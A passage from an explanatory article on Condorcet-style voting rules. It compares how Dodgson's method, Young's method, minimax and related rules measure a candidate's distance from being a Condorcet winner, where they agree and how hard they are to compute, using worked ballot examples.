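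In the twelve-voter example, A then needs 2 swaps and D needs 1, so D wins, and still wins however many times the ballots are copied. In the nine-voter election, half a ballot is enough to cancel a defeat by one vote. A has three such defeats, so it needs one and a half swaps. B, C and D each have one defeat by three votes, so they also need one and a half. All four candidates tie, so A lost under the ordinary swap count only because that count rounds up to whole ballots.

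McCabe-Dansted argues that counting fractions of ballots fits the principle behind Dodgson's method better than counting whole ballots. He also proves that, for a given number of candidates, the fractional count stays within a fixed distance of the whole-number count if both measure the changes needed to make a candidate a weak Condorcet winner. This is because rounding up adds at most one ballot for each kind of change, and the number of kinds depends on the number of candidates, not voters. With four candidates, the gap is always less than 49 swaps. A gap near that limit would be very large for a committee of twelve, but it would matter little in a city, where even close elections usually have margins of hundreds or thousands of votes.

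He proposes another version, Dodgson Relaxed, which divides ballots but keeps each requirement a whole number. It gives up homogeneity to stay closer to the original method, and it can still separate candidates who tie under the ordinary count. When he rounded its scores up, they gave the same winner as the ordinary count in all but one of 43 million simulated elections.

The fractional rule is not monotonic either. In the 43-voter example, A needs two and a half swaps and C needs three, because C has to gain one and a half votes and each vote takes two swaps. After the two voters raise A, C needs only one and a half swaps, so the winner changes from A to C, as it does under the original rule.

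In *Socially Desirable Approximations for Dodgson's Voting Rule*, Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2014) modify Dodgson's method to make it monotonic. Their rule keeps the ordinary winners and adds every candidate who would have won before some voters moved that candidate up. In the 43-voter example, A still wins after the rise, tied with C. They prove that a winner under this rule never needs more than twice as many swaps as the candidate who needs the fewest. This is because raising a candidate can save a rival at most one swap on each ballot the rival uses, so it can at most halve the rival's count. C's fall from 4 to 2 reaches that limit. They also show that no monotonic substitute for the swap count can guarantee a factor below two. They take this as a sign that Dodgson's method is close to monotonic, although their rule has the drawback of producing more ties.

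Tideman suggested a simpler rule that has both properties. It adds up the margins by which each candidate loses and elects the candidate with the smallest total. This would give the same result as Dodgson's method if a tiny fraction of a vote could break a tie and if candidates were always ranked just below the rivals they had to pass. Copying all the ballots multiplies every total by the same number, so the order of the candidates doesn't change. Moving candidate X up on a ballot cannot increase X's total or reduce anyone else's. In the twelve-voter election, D wins with a total of 2, against 4 for each of the others. In the 43-voter election, C's total is 3 and A's is 5, so C wins before any ballots are changed.

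Caragiannis and colleagues show that, with m candidates, the swap count of Tideman's winner can exceed the lowest swap count by a factor of roughly m log m, and that no homogeneous substitute can guarantee a much smaller factor. The gap again comes from ties. A candidate who ties with many rivals may need a fair number of swaps in a small election. Copying the ballots barely raises that number, but it multiplies the number of swaps needed to reverse a real defeat. With enough copies, the tied candidate has a lower count than a candidate with a real defeat, and a homogeneous rule must then prefer the tied candidate in the small election too. Caragiannis and colleagues regard the factor as acceptable in political elections, where there are few candidates, but as a further argument against Dodgson's idea where there are many.

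In Darlington's election with 25 voters, B still wins with either fractions of a swap or Tideman's totals. With fractions, A needs 10 swaps, B four and a half, and C five and a half. Tideman's totals, which add up each candidate's margins of defeat, are 20 for A, 9 for B and 11 for C. Both rules still count A's losses to D, E and F in full.

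## How do Young's method and minimax count changes?

Dodgson's method and the voter replacement rule both change what is on the ballots. Young's method removes as few ballots as possible to make a candidate the Condorcet winner, without altering the rest. Minimax amounts to counting the new ballots a candidate would need, although it is usually defined only in terms of margins of defeat.

### Removing ballots

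The economist H. Peyton Young published his method in "Extending Condorcet's Rule" (1977). A candidate's deletion count is the smallest number of ballots that must be removed to make that candidate a Condorcet winner among the remaining voters, and the candidate with the lowest count wins. Young was looking for the largest group of voters that has a Condorcet winner, and the winner's count is the number of voters outside that group. Elkind and colleagues point out that nobody really loses their vote under this method.

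Young asked only for a weak Condorcet winner, who beats or ties every rival. In their handbook chapter, Caragiannis and colleagues call the version that requires a strict winner StrongYoung, and note that some papers study it under Young's name without mentioning the difference. For example, Rothe, Spakowski and Vogel (2001), in *Exact Complexity of the Winner Problem for Young Elections*, attribute to Young a rule that requires the candidate to win every contest by a strict majority.

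The weak count always exists, because every contest is a tie when no ballots are left. The strict count is infinite by convention if no removal of ballots can make the candidate win, as happens when every voter ranks the candidate last. If at least one voter ranks the candidate first, the strict count is finite, because the candidate wins once all the other ballots are removed.

In the nine-voter election (three ABCD ballots, one ADBC, three CDBA and two DBCA), the counts are as follows.

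| Candidate | Largest defeat | Weak deletion count | Strict deletion count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | impossible |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Removing a ballot changes each margin by exactly one, up or down. A candidate's weak count is therefore at least the size of their largest defeat, and the strict count of a candidate who has lost a contest is at least one more than their largest defeat. Every number in the table except B's strict count is as low as these limits allow.

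Removing one of the five ballots that rank A last leaves A tied with every other candidate at 4 to 4, and removing a second lets A beat each of them 4 to 3. For C to tie with B, three of the six ballots that rank B above C must be removed. Removing a fourth makes C the winner, because three of the five remaining ballots are CDBA. D ties with C if the three ABCD ballots are removed, and wins if one CDBA ballot is also removed.

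B can tie with both A and D if we remove the ADBC ballot and two of the five ballots that rank A last. But removing ballots can never make B a strict winner. B would need a majority over A and a majority over D. Any two majorities of the same ballots share at least one ballot, so some ballot would have to rank B above both A and D. No ballot does, because all five voters who prefer B to A also prefer D to B.

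Both versions of Young's method elect A, whom five of the nine voters rank last.

Choosing which ballots to remove can be tricky, because the same ballot may hurt a candidate in one contest and help in another. The handbook chapter gives an example with six voters. Two rank the candidates ABCD, and the other four rank them ABDC, CADB, DBAC and DBCA. B loses to A by 4 to 2 and ties with D, so B needs at least two removals to become a weak winner. Removing both ABCD ballots ties B with A, but B then loses to D by 3 to 1. Removing one ABCD ballot and the CADB ballot leaves B tied with both A and D.

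Copying every ballot the same number of times can also change the result under Young's method, a defect it shares with Dodgson's. Rothe and colleagues credit this finding to Fishburn, who adapted an example of Young's with 37 voters and five candidates. An example with fifteen voters shows the defect in the strict version. Suppose four voters rank the candidates PQXR, four QRXP and four RPXQ, and one each ranks them XPQR, XQRP and XRPQ. X loses to every rival by 8 to 7, while P, Q and R each lose once, by 10 to 5. All four candidates need six removals, so they tie. If we double every ballot, X needs nine removals and the others need eleven, so X wins outright.

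As with Dodgson's method, the number of changes needed to turn a tie into a win stays the same however many copies there are, but here X needs more than the others. Each of the twelve ballots that hurt X also ranks one rival below X, so X needs three of them removed, one of each kind, to gain a single vote against every rival. P, Q and R each need only one removal to turn a tie into a win.

### Adding ballots

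Suppose new voters all rank X first. Each gives X one more vote against every rival, which reduces every margin against X by one. If X's largest defeat is by d votes, d new ballots make it a tie and d + 1 make it a win. X then wins every other contest too, because no other margin against X was larger. So the addition count of any candidate who has lost a contest is their largest defeat plus one.

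Minimax elects the candidate whose largest defeat is smallest. The addition count is always one more than the margin of that defeat, so minimax elects the candidate who needs the fewest new supporters to become a strict Condorcet winner. In the nine-voter election, A needs two new supporters, while B, C and D each need four, so A wins again.

Elkind and colleagues prove the same result in terms of votes. If there are n voters, and t is the fewest votes X receives in any contest, X needs n − 2t + 1 new ballots. A's worst result is 4 votes out of 9, so A needs 2 new ballots. The winner is the candidate whose minimum number of votes is highest, which is why the rule is also commonly called maximin.

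The names can refer to different rules when voters leave candidates tied or unranked. Darlington lists three definitions of a candidate's largest loss: the largest margin of defeat, the most votes cast for the opponent in a contest the candidate lost, and the most votes cast for the opponent in any contest. With complete rankings, all three give the same winner. Otherwise, only the largest margin can be read as a count of new ballots, because each new ballot for the candidate reduces the margin by one, however many voters abstained.

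Allowing removals as well as additions would not reduce the number of ballots X needs. Elkind and colleagues show that, in any mixture of the two, we can replace each removal with a new ballot that ranks X first, and X will do at least as well in every contest. The strict deletion count is therefore never lower than the addition count. We can't always replace an addition with a removal, since removing a ballot may take votes away from X.

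This asymmetry complicated their classification of voting rules by consensus and distance. For minimax, the distance between two elections can simply be the number of ballots added or removed. For Young's method, they had to construct a more artificial distance, which is prohibitively large for any change that both adds and removes ballots.

Young thought that his method and minimax would probably give very similar results. They do in Darlington's mayoral election with 605 voters, where D loses to each of the other three candidates by one vote. Adding two supporters of D, or removing two of the voters who rank D last, would make D the strict Condorcet winner. Every other candidate would need more than 200 ballots added or more than 200 removed.

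### The origins of minimax

Darlington says that Duncan Black in 1958, Paul Simpson in 1969 and Gerald Kramer in 1977 each invented minimax independently. Black described the rule in his book but never recommended it. Many authors call it the Simpson–Kramer rule, and *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) credits those two.

Brandt and colleagues trace the rule back to Condorcet. With three candidates, Condorcet's advice picks the same winner as the rule, so the attribution is reasonable. It is harder to defend with four or more, where his advice is ambiguous.

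Minimax had few admirers for decades, probably because it can elect someone like A in the nine-voter election. Restricting it to the Smith set prevents this. Its reputation has since improved. In 2006 Tideman placed it among the five most supportable of 22 voting systems. In 2017 the computer scientist Andrew Myers made it the default on his website, the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, which had handled over 30,000 private elections and polls by the time of Darlington's 2023 paper. Myers said his main reason was an earlier version of Darlington's 2018 paper.

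### Six ways a voter can shift

In that 2018 paper, Darlington argues that minimax takes account of more kinds of change than Young's method. If B has lost to A, a voter can shift towards B by moving from supporting A to abstaining, from abstaining to supporting B, or from supporting A to supporting B. The reverse shifts towards A make six in all. Darlington gives a switch between A and B twice the weight of the other shifts and counts any shift towards A as negative, so the total is the change in B's margin of defeat. He concludes that minimax, which uses margins, reflects all six shifts, while Young's method counts only the shift from supporting A to abstaining.

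The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't favour either rule when there are only two candidates. If B loses to A by d votes, B needs d + 1 removals or d + 1 additions to win, so the two counts are the same. They can differ only when a candidate has several rivals, and the margins don't show whether the same voter can help that candidate in more than one contest.

Two earlier three-ballot elections show this, because they have identical head-to-head results but different deletion counts for X. In the first (PQXR, RPXQ and QRXP), removing any ballot helps X against two rivals but hurts X against the third. X can't tie with all three until every ballot is gone, so its weak deletion count is 3 and its strict one is infinite. In the second (PQRX, XRPQ and QRPX), removing one of the two ballots that rank X last gives X three ties, and removing both makes X the strict winner, so the counts are 1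 and 2. X's addition count is 2 in both elections.

Deleting a ballot helps X in the contests where that voter preferred the rival, but X loses a supporter in the others. Young's method includes these losses in its deletion count, so it is not quite true that the method considers only one of the six shifts.

This difference can change who wins. On the 29 ballots that Elkind and colleagues used to distinguish the voter replacement rule from Young's method, Young's method elects P, but minimax elects X, who needs only four new supporters. X needs twelve removals because X loses three contests by 3 votes each, a total of 9, and that total must fall to −3 before X can win all three. Each removal reduces it by at most one. Darlington's claim that other types of change "can be transformed into numbers of new voters" holds only for one contest at a time.

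His argument also doesn't explain why the largest defeat should decide the winner. Tideman's simpler substitute for Dodgson's method also uses margins, but adds them up across all of a candidate's defeats.

Darlington's weights support a better argument for minimax. Suppose X may use any combination of changes, where removing or adding a ballot has weight 1 and rewriting one has weight 2. A change can reduce a margin by at most its weight. If X's largest defeat is by d votes, X therefore needs changes with a total weight of at least d + 1, and adding d + 1 supporters is enough. So minimax elects the candidate who needs the smallest total weight of changes to become the Condorcet winner.

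This argument depends on allowing new voters who all rank X first. Adding them is always among the options that need the fewest changes, because each one helps X in every contest at once, which an existing voter may be unable to do. If we want to know how many of the actual voters keep X from winning, hypothetical new voters are irrelevant, and the deletion count or the changed-ballot count is a more direct measure.

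### More support and more voters

Both rules are monotonic when the set of voters is fixed, which means that moving the winner up on some ballots cannot make that candidate lose. Under minimax, raising X cannot increase X's largest defeat or reduce anyone else's. Under Young's method, raising X cannot increase the number of ballots X needs removed or reduce the number any rival needs removed. This is because any set of removals that was enough for X before the change is still enough afterwards, and any set that is enough for a rival afterwards was also enough before.

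Young's method and minimax differ when new voters join. Pérez (2001), in *The Strong No Show Paradoxes are a common flaw in Condorcet voting*, examined two especially bad outcomes, in which a voter's favourite loses or her last choice wins because she voted. Every Condorcet-consistent rule that Pérez knew of can produce both, except minimax and Young's method. An earlier paper, *A Strong No Show Paradox is a common flaw in Condorcet Voting* (Pérez, 1998), covers only the first outcome, for which minimax is the sole exception. Under Young's method, therefore, voting can make a voter's favourite lose but cannot make her last choice win.

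Minimax avoids both results. If a new ballot ranks X first, every margin against X shrinks by one and no other candidate's largest defeat shrinks by more than one, so X cannot fall behind. If the ballot ranks X last, every margin against X grows by one and no other candidate's largest defeat grows by more than one, so X cannot catch up.

The argument about last choices also works for Young's method. If a new voter ranks X last, the previous winner needs at most one more ballot removed, the new one. X needs at least one more removed, so X still can't win.

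The argument about favourites no longer holds, because a new ballot saves its first choice at least one removal but may save its second choice several, so the second choice can overtake the favourite. In the 29-voter election, for example, X needed three ballots removed to gain one vote against each of P, Q and R. If a fifth candidate stood and a new voter ranked that candidate first and X second, X would gain those three votes without any removals.

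Ten voters are enough for this to happen under the strict version.

| Number of voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 3 | PYXQ |
| 3 | QYXP |
| 2 | XPYQ |
| 2 | XQYP |

X loses only to Y, by 6 to 4, and needs three removals. P and Q each lose to X by 7 to 3 and need at least five. Y ties with P and Q, but no removal can make Y a strict winner, because every ballot ranks either P or Q above Y. X therefore wins. If one more voter arrives and chooses XYPQ, Y beats each of the other three by 6 to 5 and becomes the Condorcet winner. The new voter would have done better to stay at home. (Young's own version elects Y from the start, since Y is already a weak Condorcet winner.)

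Felsenthal and Nurmi (2017), in *Eight Voting Rules Susceptible to Types of Monotonicity Failure Under Variable Electorates*, consider both kinds of failure particularly serious because they may discourage people from voting. According to Darlington, their book finds that only five of 18 voting rules are monotonic both with a fixed electorate and when voters join. The five are plurality, Borda's method, approval voting, range voting (in which voters score the candidates) and minimax. Of these, only minimax is Condorcet-consistent. Young's method is monotonic only with a fixed electorate, so Darlington's earlier statement that it "lacks monotonicity" is correct only because his definition of the term also covers the case where voters join.

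Under minimax, voters can still get a worse result by turning out. Darlington gives an example with 16 voters in which the largest defeats of A, B, C and D are 10, 4, 6 and 10, so B wins. Two more voters then join, both ranking the candidates in the order A, B, C, D. Their ballots increase B's loss to A and reduce C's loss to D, so the largest defeats become 8, 6, 4 and 12. C now wins, although both newcomers prefer B to C. This is milder than the failures that Pérez studied, because the newcomers' favourite was already losing and their last choice still loses. Darlington finds the result reasonable given the newcomers' full rankings.

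Minimax's immunity to the worse failures also depends on voters ranking candidates without ties. *Condorcet's principle and the strong no-show paradoxes* proves that with at least four candidates and ballots that allow ties, every Condorcet-consistent rule can produce both failures. For instance, a ballot that ranks X and Z equal first doesn't reduce X's defeat by Z, but it can reduce the largest defeat of a candidate ranked below them.

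## When do the different counts pick the same winner?

The nine-voter election (three ABCD ballots, one ADBC, three CDBA and two DBCA) shows that the counts can disagree. Here are all four counts, with both versions of the deletion count.

| Candidate | Changed ballots | Swaps | Deletions (weak) | Deletions (strict) | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | impossible | 4 |
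| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

A wins if we count changed, removed or added ballots, but B, C and D tie if we count swaps. Changing, removing or adding one ballot can help A in all three of the contests it loses, while a swap can help in only one.

### Three candidates

With three candidates and an odd number of voters, the four counts always agree. If there is no Condorcet winner, the majorities form a cycle in which each candidate loses exactly once, and every count depends only on the size of that defeat.

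Suppose there are n voters, and A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A by d votes. A's addition count is d + 1. Its changed-ballot count is its requirement against C, which is the smallest whole number above d/2.

The swap count is the same if C is directly above A on enough ballots. Of the (n + d)/2 ballots that rank C above A, only the CBA ballots have B in between. There are fewer than n/2 CBA ballots, because everyone who votes CBA prefers B to A, and A beats B. So C is directly above A on more than d/2 ballots, which is enough.

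A needs d deletions to tie with C and d + 1 to win, as long as they don't erase A's lead over B. Only deleting CAB ballots reduces that lead. Since B beats C, fewer than n/2 voters choose CAB, so more than d/2 ballots rank both B and C above A. At least half of the deletions can come from these ballots, so A's lead over B need not shrink.

Condorcet's second example, with 60 voters, works out as follows.

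| Candidate | Only defeat | Changed ballots | Swaps | Deletions (strict) | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | by 10, to C | 6 | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| B | by 6, to A | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| C | by 24, to B | 13 | 13 | 25 | 25 |

Every count elects B, as Condorcet did.

With an even number of voters, contests can be tied, so it matters whether the goal is a strict or a weak Condorcet winner. Suppose there are two ballots, ABC and CAB. Neither A nor C loses a contest, so they tie under minimax. But A needs one swap to become the strict Condorcet winner, and C needs two. If the goal is a weak Condorcet winner, neither needs any swaps, and the rules agree. With that goal, they agree in every three-candidate election, because if there is no weak Condorcet winner, each candidate must lose one of the three contests, which makes a cycle.

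Brandt and colleagues list Dodgson's method, Young's method and minimax among several rules that are identical for three candidates. They credit this result to a 2014 working paper by Sébastien Courtin and co-authors.

Another argument for this winner doesn't involve counting changes. Brandt and colleagues prove that, for three candidates, every Condorcet-consistent, homogeneous rule under which no voter can gain by abstaining is a refinement of minimax, so its winners are always among the minimax winners. The result assumes that voters judge a tie by the tied candidate they like best.

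Condorcet's 60 voters illustrate the proof. Suppose such a rule elected C, alone or in a tie. Now add 23 voters who rank the candidates CBA. C must still be among the winners, since otherwise one of these voters would have done better by not voting. But B now beats C by 1 vote and A by 17, so B is the Condorcet winner and must win alone. The rule therefore can't have elected C with the original 60 voters.

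To rule out A as well, we can double all the ballots, as homogeneity allows, so that B loses to A by 12, A to C by 20, and C to B by 48. Adding 15 voters who rank C first, A second and B last changes these margins to 27, 35 and 33. A and C now each lose to a candidate whose own defeat is smaller, so the argument used against C excludes both, and B wins alone. B is the new voters' last choice, so they would have done better to stay away if A had been among the winners before they joined. This rules out A and leaves only B.

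Minimax has the property, with or without a fixed order for breaking ties, but not every refinement of minimax does. One that lacks it is the strict version of Nanson's rule, which repeatedly drops the candidates whose Borda scores are below average. With two ballots each of ACB, BAC and CBA, this rule gives a three-way tie. If a seventh voter then votes CAB, A wins alone, so the new voter's first choice, C, is no longer among the winners.

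*An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* also concludes that a rule must refine minimax, but from different requirements, including that extra first-place votes never make a winner lose and that spoilers cannot change the result. Someone who wants a Condorcet-consistent rule for three candidates therefore has good reasons to choose minimax or a refinement of it, without having to decide what counts as a change. Brandt and colleagues stress that their own argument doesn't extend to four or more candidates, because of Moulin's theorem about voters who gain by staying at home.

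### Four or more candidates

With more candidates the counts can separate, but only within limits. For any candidate X in an election with m candidates:

largest requirement ≤ changed ballots ≤ sum of requirements ≤ swaps ≤ (m − 1) × changed ballots

The first and third inequalities are the lower bounds given earlier for the changed-ballot count and the swap count. The second holds because X could meet each requirement by changing a separate set of ballots, and the total changed would be at most the sum of the requirements. The last holds because X can become the Condorcet winner by moving to the top of every ballot in the smallest set that can be changed to make X the Condorcet winner, which takes at most m − 1 swaps per ballot.

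*Efficient, deterministic voting rules that approximate Dodgson and Young scores* (Covey and Homan, 2018) gives an example with two ABCDE ballots, two DAECB ballots and one CEBDA ballot. C loses only to A, by 4 to 1, and needs two more votes to beat A. All four ballots that rank A above C have another candidate between them, so gaining each vote takes two swaps. The five numbers for C are 2, 2, 2, 4 and 8. D loses to both B and C by 3 to 2, and changing one ABCDE ballot would reverse both results, so D's numbers are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4.

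These inequalities give a simple test for agreement. Suppose that X needs k changed ballots and every other candidate needs more than (m − 1)k. The voter replacement rule then elects X. So do two other rules:

- **Dodgson's method.** X needs at most (m − 1)k swaps. Everyone else needs at least as many swaps as changed ballots, which is more than (m − 1)k.
- **Minimax.** None of X's requirements is above k. Any other candidate has at most m − 1 requirements, and they add up to more than (m − 1)k, so at least one is above k. A larger requirement means a larger defeat.

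In Darlington's mayoral election with 605 voters, D needs one changed ballot and the other three candidates need at least 101 each. With four candidates the threshold is 3, so we can tell without counting any swaps that all three rules must elect D. In the nine-voter election, A needs one changed ballot and the others need two, which is too close for the test to apply.

For Dodgson's method, the threshold can't be lower. Suppose fifteen voters rank A, B and C in a cycle, with five voters each for ABC, BCA and CAB. Seven voters put a fourth candidate, D, above the other three, and eight put D below them. D loses every contest by 8 to 7, and needs one changed ballot or three swaps. A, B and C each lose once, by 10 to 5, and need three changed ballots or three swaps. They need exactly three times as many changed ballots as D, but all four candidates need the same number of swaps, so Dodgson's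 method gives a four-way tie.

Even when the rules disagree, the minimax winner's swap count is at most m² times the lowest, as Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2010) prove in *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections*. The inequalities above give a slightly better factor of (m − 1)². The minimax winner's swap count is at most (m − 1)² times its own largest requirement. No other candidate has a smaller largest requirement, so no other candidate's swap count can be below the minimax winner's largest requirement. The bound is still loose, since with four candidates it allows the minimax winner to need nine times as many swaps as the Dodgson winner.

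### Where Young's method escapes the limits

The inequalities say nothing about deletions. In the nine-voter election B needs only two changed ballots, but its strict deletion count is infinite.

The strict version of Young's method can therefore disagree with the other rules even when they pass the test easily. Take these 21 ballots:

| Number of voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 7 | PXRQ |
| 7 | QXRP |
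| 3 | RPXQ |
| 4 | RQXP |

X beats R by 14 to 7 and P by 11 to 10, but loses to Q by 11 to 10. Swapping Q and X on one QXRP ballot would make X the Condorcet winner. P, Q and R each lose a contest by 14 to 7, so each needs four changed ballots, more than the threshold of 3. The voter replacement rule, Dodgson's method and minimax all elect X.

But every ballot ranks either P or Q above X, so X's strict deletion count is infinite, for the same reason as B's. P, Q and R need eight removals each, so they tie under the strict version. Young's original version elects X, because removing one QXRP ballot leaves X tied with P and Q and ahead of R. The strict version excludes a candidate who is one swap away from winning outright, which is a strong reason to prefer the original.

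### Counting contests instead of voters

Copeland's rule scores each candidate by the number of rivals they beat minus the number who beat them, and elects the candidate with the highest score. *The Copeland rule and Condorcet's principle* (Klamler, 2005) shows that this rule also elects the candidate closest to being a Condorcet winner, if closeness depends on the results of the contests and not on the votes behind them.

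In his measure, reversing a defeat counts as 2 and turning a tie into a win counts as 1. If X beats w rivals, ties with t and loses to l, its distance from being a Condorcet winner is 2l + t. Since w + t + l = m − 1, this distance equals (m − 1) − (w − l), where w − l is X's Copeland score. A candidate with a higher Copeland score is therefore closer to being a Condorcet winner.

This measure treats a defeat by one vote and a unanimous defeat as equally easy to reverse. In a three-candidate cycle, every candidate has one win and one defeat, so all three tie under Copeland's rule, however unequal the margins. In the mayoral election, D is furthest from being a Condorcet winner because D loses three contests, although one voter could reverse them all. A, B and C tie for first place, each with a single defeat by more than 200 votes.

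The two ideas of closeness can conflict completely. In *A comparison of the Dodgson method and the Copeland rule*, Klamler (2003) ranks all the candidates by their swap counts and proves that the Copeland winner can come anywhere in this Dodgson ranking, and that the Copeland ranking is sometimes its exact reverse. Klamler suggests that this result could serve as an argument for Copeland's rule, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who cares how many more voters a candidate needs to win.

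### Looking for a whole ranking

Kemeny's rule counts swaps, as Dodgson's method does, but it chooses the ranking of all the candidates that would take the fewest swaps to put on every ballot. This ranking also overrules the smallest total of majority margins. Dodgson's method needs only one candidate to beat all the others, who can remain in a cycle among themselves.

*A comparison of Dodgson's method and Kemeny's rule* (Ratliff 2001) uses geometry to explain how the two can conflict. With four or more candidates, the Dodgson winner can come anywhere in the Kemeny ranking, even last. This happens in the 29-voter election with ten DABC ballots, eight BCAD, seven CABD and four DCAB, where Dodgson's method elects D, an absolute loser. The Kemeny ranking is CABD, which disagrees with only one pairwise result, B's 18 to 11 win over C.

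Klamler (2004), in *The Dodgson ranking and its relation to Kemeny's method and Slater's rule*, proves that Kemeny's winner can come anywhere in the Dodgson ranking. So can the winner under Slater's rule, which chooses the ranking that reverses the fewest contests, whatever their margins.

### How far the winner can fall in Borda's ranking

*A comparison of Dodgson's method and the Borda count* (Ratliff 2002) compares the two methods in an election with 30 voters. The Borda count gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked lower on a ballot.

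| Number of voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 10 | ABCD |
| 7 | CDBA |
| 3 | ADCB |
| 3 | DCAB |
| 7 | BDAC |

A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. In the two remaining contests, A beats C and B beats D.

| Candidate | Defeats | Swap count | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | by 4 to D | 3 | 49 |
| B | by 2 to A | 2 | 48 |
| C | by 4 to B, by 10 to A | 9 | 40 |
| D | by 4 to C, by 4 to B | 6 | 43 |

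Dodgson's method and the other three counts elect B, but Borda's method elects A by one point. A's 20 to 10 win over C adds to its Borda total, which helps A against every other candidate. Under Dodgson's method, the size of that win affects only the number of vote changes C needs, because C has to reverse it.

B is still second under Borda's method, but Ratliff proves that with four or more candidates, the Dodgson winner can come anywhere in the Borda ranking, including last. The same holds for every method that gives a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot, including plurality. Ratliff counts swaps only for candidates in the Smith set, but this does not prevent the disagreement, because every candidate in the elections he constructs belongs to that set.

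Ratliff's construction uses groups of ballots that affect the head-to-head contests but not the order on points. If one voter each chooses ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, every candidate appears once in every position, so all four get the same number of points. But A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, all by 3 to 1. He combines many such groups, in unequal numbers, to give one chosen candidate the lowest swap count. He then adds other ballots that put the candidates in any desired order on points but change the margins too little to affect the Dodgson winner.

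A Condorcet winner can never come last under Borda's method, because winning every contest guarantees an above-average total. In a three-candidate cycle, the candidate with the smallest defeat cannot come last alone, because its one win is at least as large as its one defeat. With four candidates and no Condorcet winner, the other counts can all elect the candidate who comes last under Borda. In the nine-voter election, changed ballots, deletions and additions all elect A, who has 12 Borda points while B, C and D have 14 each.

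## How hard is it to find the winner and check the result?

Anyone with the table of head-to-head margins can find the minimax winner by comparing the candidates' largest defeats. Even ten candidates produce only 45 contests. The other three counts depend on the individual ballots, and computer scientists have proved that all three can be very hard to compute when there are many candidates and voters.

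### Which ballots to choose

According to Elkind and colleagues, the difference arises because new supporters of X all help equally, so only their number matters, whereas to change or remove existing ballots, we have to choose which ones. An example with four voters is enough to show why this choice is a problem.

| Voter | Ballot | Rivals above X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PSXQR | P and S |
| 2 | PQXRS | P and Q |
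| 3 | QRXPS | Q and R |
| 4 | RSXPQ | R and S |

X ties with each of its four rivals, 2 to 2, so one new supporter would make X the strict Condorcet winner. Changing one existing ballot breaks only two of the four ties, so X needs two changed ballots. Changing ballots 1 and 3 works, and so does changing 2 and 4. The other four pairs each leave a tie. For example, changing ballots 1 and 2 leaves X tied with R.

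We can draw this election as a square, with a voter at each corner and a rival on each side. A set of ballots works if it includes at least one end of every side. On a larger map of points joined by lines, finding the fewest points that touch every line is a well-known hard problem called vertex cover. Elkind and colleagues show how to turn any such map into an election, with a voter for each point, a rival for each line, and some extra voters and candidates. X can then win with k changed ballots exactly when k points are enough to touch every line. A fast way to compute the changed-ballot count would therefore also be a fast way to solve vertex cover. Trying every set of ballots is practical only in tiny elections, since there are more than 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 ballots from 100.

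### The hardness results

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that fast methods can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" answer has a short proof that is fast to check. For example, "Is X's swap count at most 12?" is in NP, because a list of 12 or fewer swaps that make X the Condorcet winner proves that the answer is "yes". A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

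John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved the first hardness result about these rules in *Voting Schemes for which It Can Be Difficult to Tell Who Won the Election* (1989). They showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether a candidate's swap count is at most a given number, and also whether a candidate has won under Dodgson's method.

*Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 1997) showed that the second problem is "complete for parallel access to NP". This means that it is among the hardest problems that a fast method could solve if it could get correct answers to one batch of NP questions. To find a Dodgson winner this way, we would ask, for every candidate and every possible number, whether the candidate's swap count is at most that number. With four candidates and nine voters, the batch contains at most 108 questions, and the answers give every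 candidate's swap count.

This result affects checking an election as well as counting it. A list of twelve swaps proves that X needs no more than twelve, but X wins only if no rival needs fewer swaps than X, which the list doesn't show. Unless some widely held beliefs about NP are wrong, there is no general way to give a short, quickly checkable proof that a candidate has won under Dodgson's method.

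Rothe and colleagues proved in a 2003 journal paper that the strict version of Young's method is exactly as hard. According to the handbook chapter by Caragiannis and colleagues, Young's original version is equally hard. Elkind and colleagues proved that finding the winner under the voter replacement rule is NP-hard, and thought it was probably as hard as under the other two.

All of this matters only if P differs from NP, as most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

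A rule that uses only margins can still be hard to compute. For example, Kemeny's rule is as hard as Dodgson's method. *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) shows that Stable Voting, another Condorcet-consistent rule, is probably harder still. But *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (2025) confirms that the Schulze method and ranked pairs, two popular rules based on margins, are fast to compute. Minimax is easy because it needs only the margins and does little computation with them.

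### Exact answers when there are few candidates

Finding the winner poses little difficulty when there are few candidates, because many ballots are then interchangeable. When a candidate X's score counts changed or removed ballots, the only relevant fact about each ballot is which rivals it ranks above X. With four candidates, there are only eight possibilities, however many people vote.

The 29-voter election in which the voter replacement rule and Young's method disagree shows how this helps. Three kinds of ballot hurt X there (PQXR, QRXP and RPXQ), and X needs two more votes against each rival. If we change a, b and c ballots of these kinds, the conditions are:

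- a + c ≥ 2, to beat P
- a + b ≥ 2, to beat Q
- b + c ≥ 2, to beat R

The smallest total that meets all three conditions is the three changed ballots found earlier, one of each kind.

This is a small integer linear program, which means minimising a total under conditions like these, using only whole numbers for the unknowns. Hendrik Lenstra proved in 1983 that such programs can be solved quickly if the number of unknowns is fixed. Bartholdi and his co-authors wrote one for the swap count, and Young had already written one for his own method. The swap count needs more unknowns because it also depends on the order of the rivals above X and on how far X rises.

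The whole-number condition makes these problems hard. With one ballot of each of the three kinds, X needs one more vote against each rival. Changing half of each ballot would meet all three conditions with a total of one and a half changes, but changing whole ballots takes two. Rothe and colleagues prove that winners under Fishburn's version of Dodgson's method, which allows fractions, can be found quickly however many candidates there are. Young had shown the same for a fractional version of his method.

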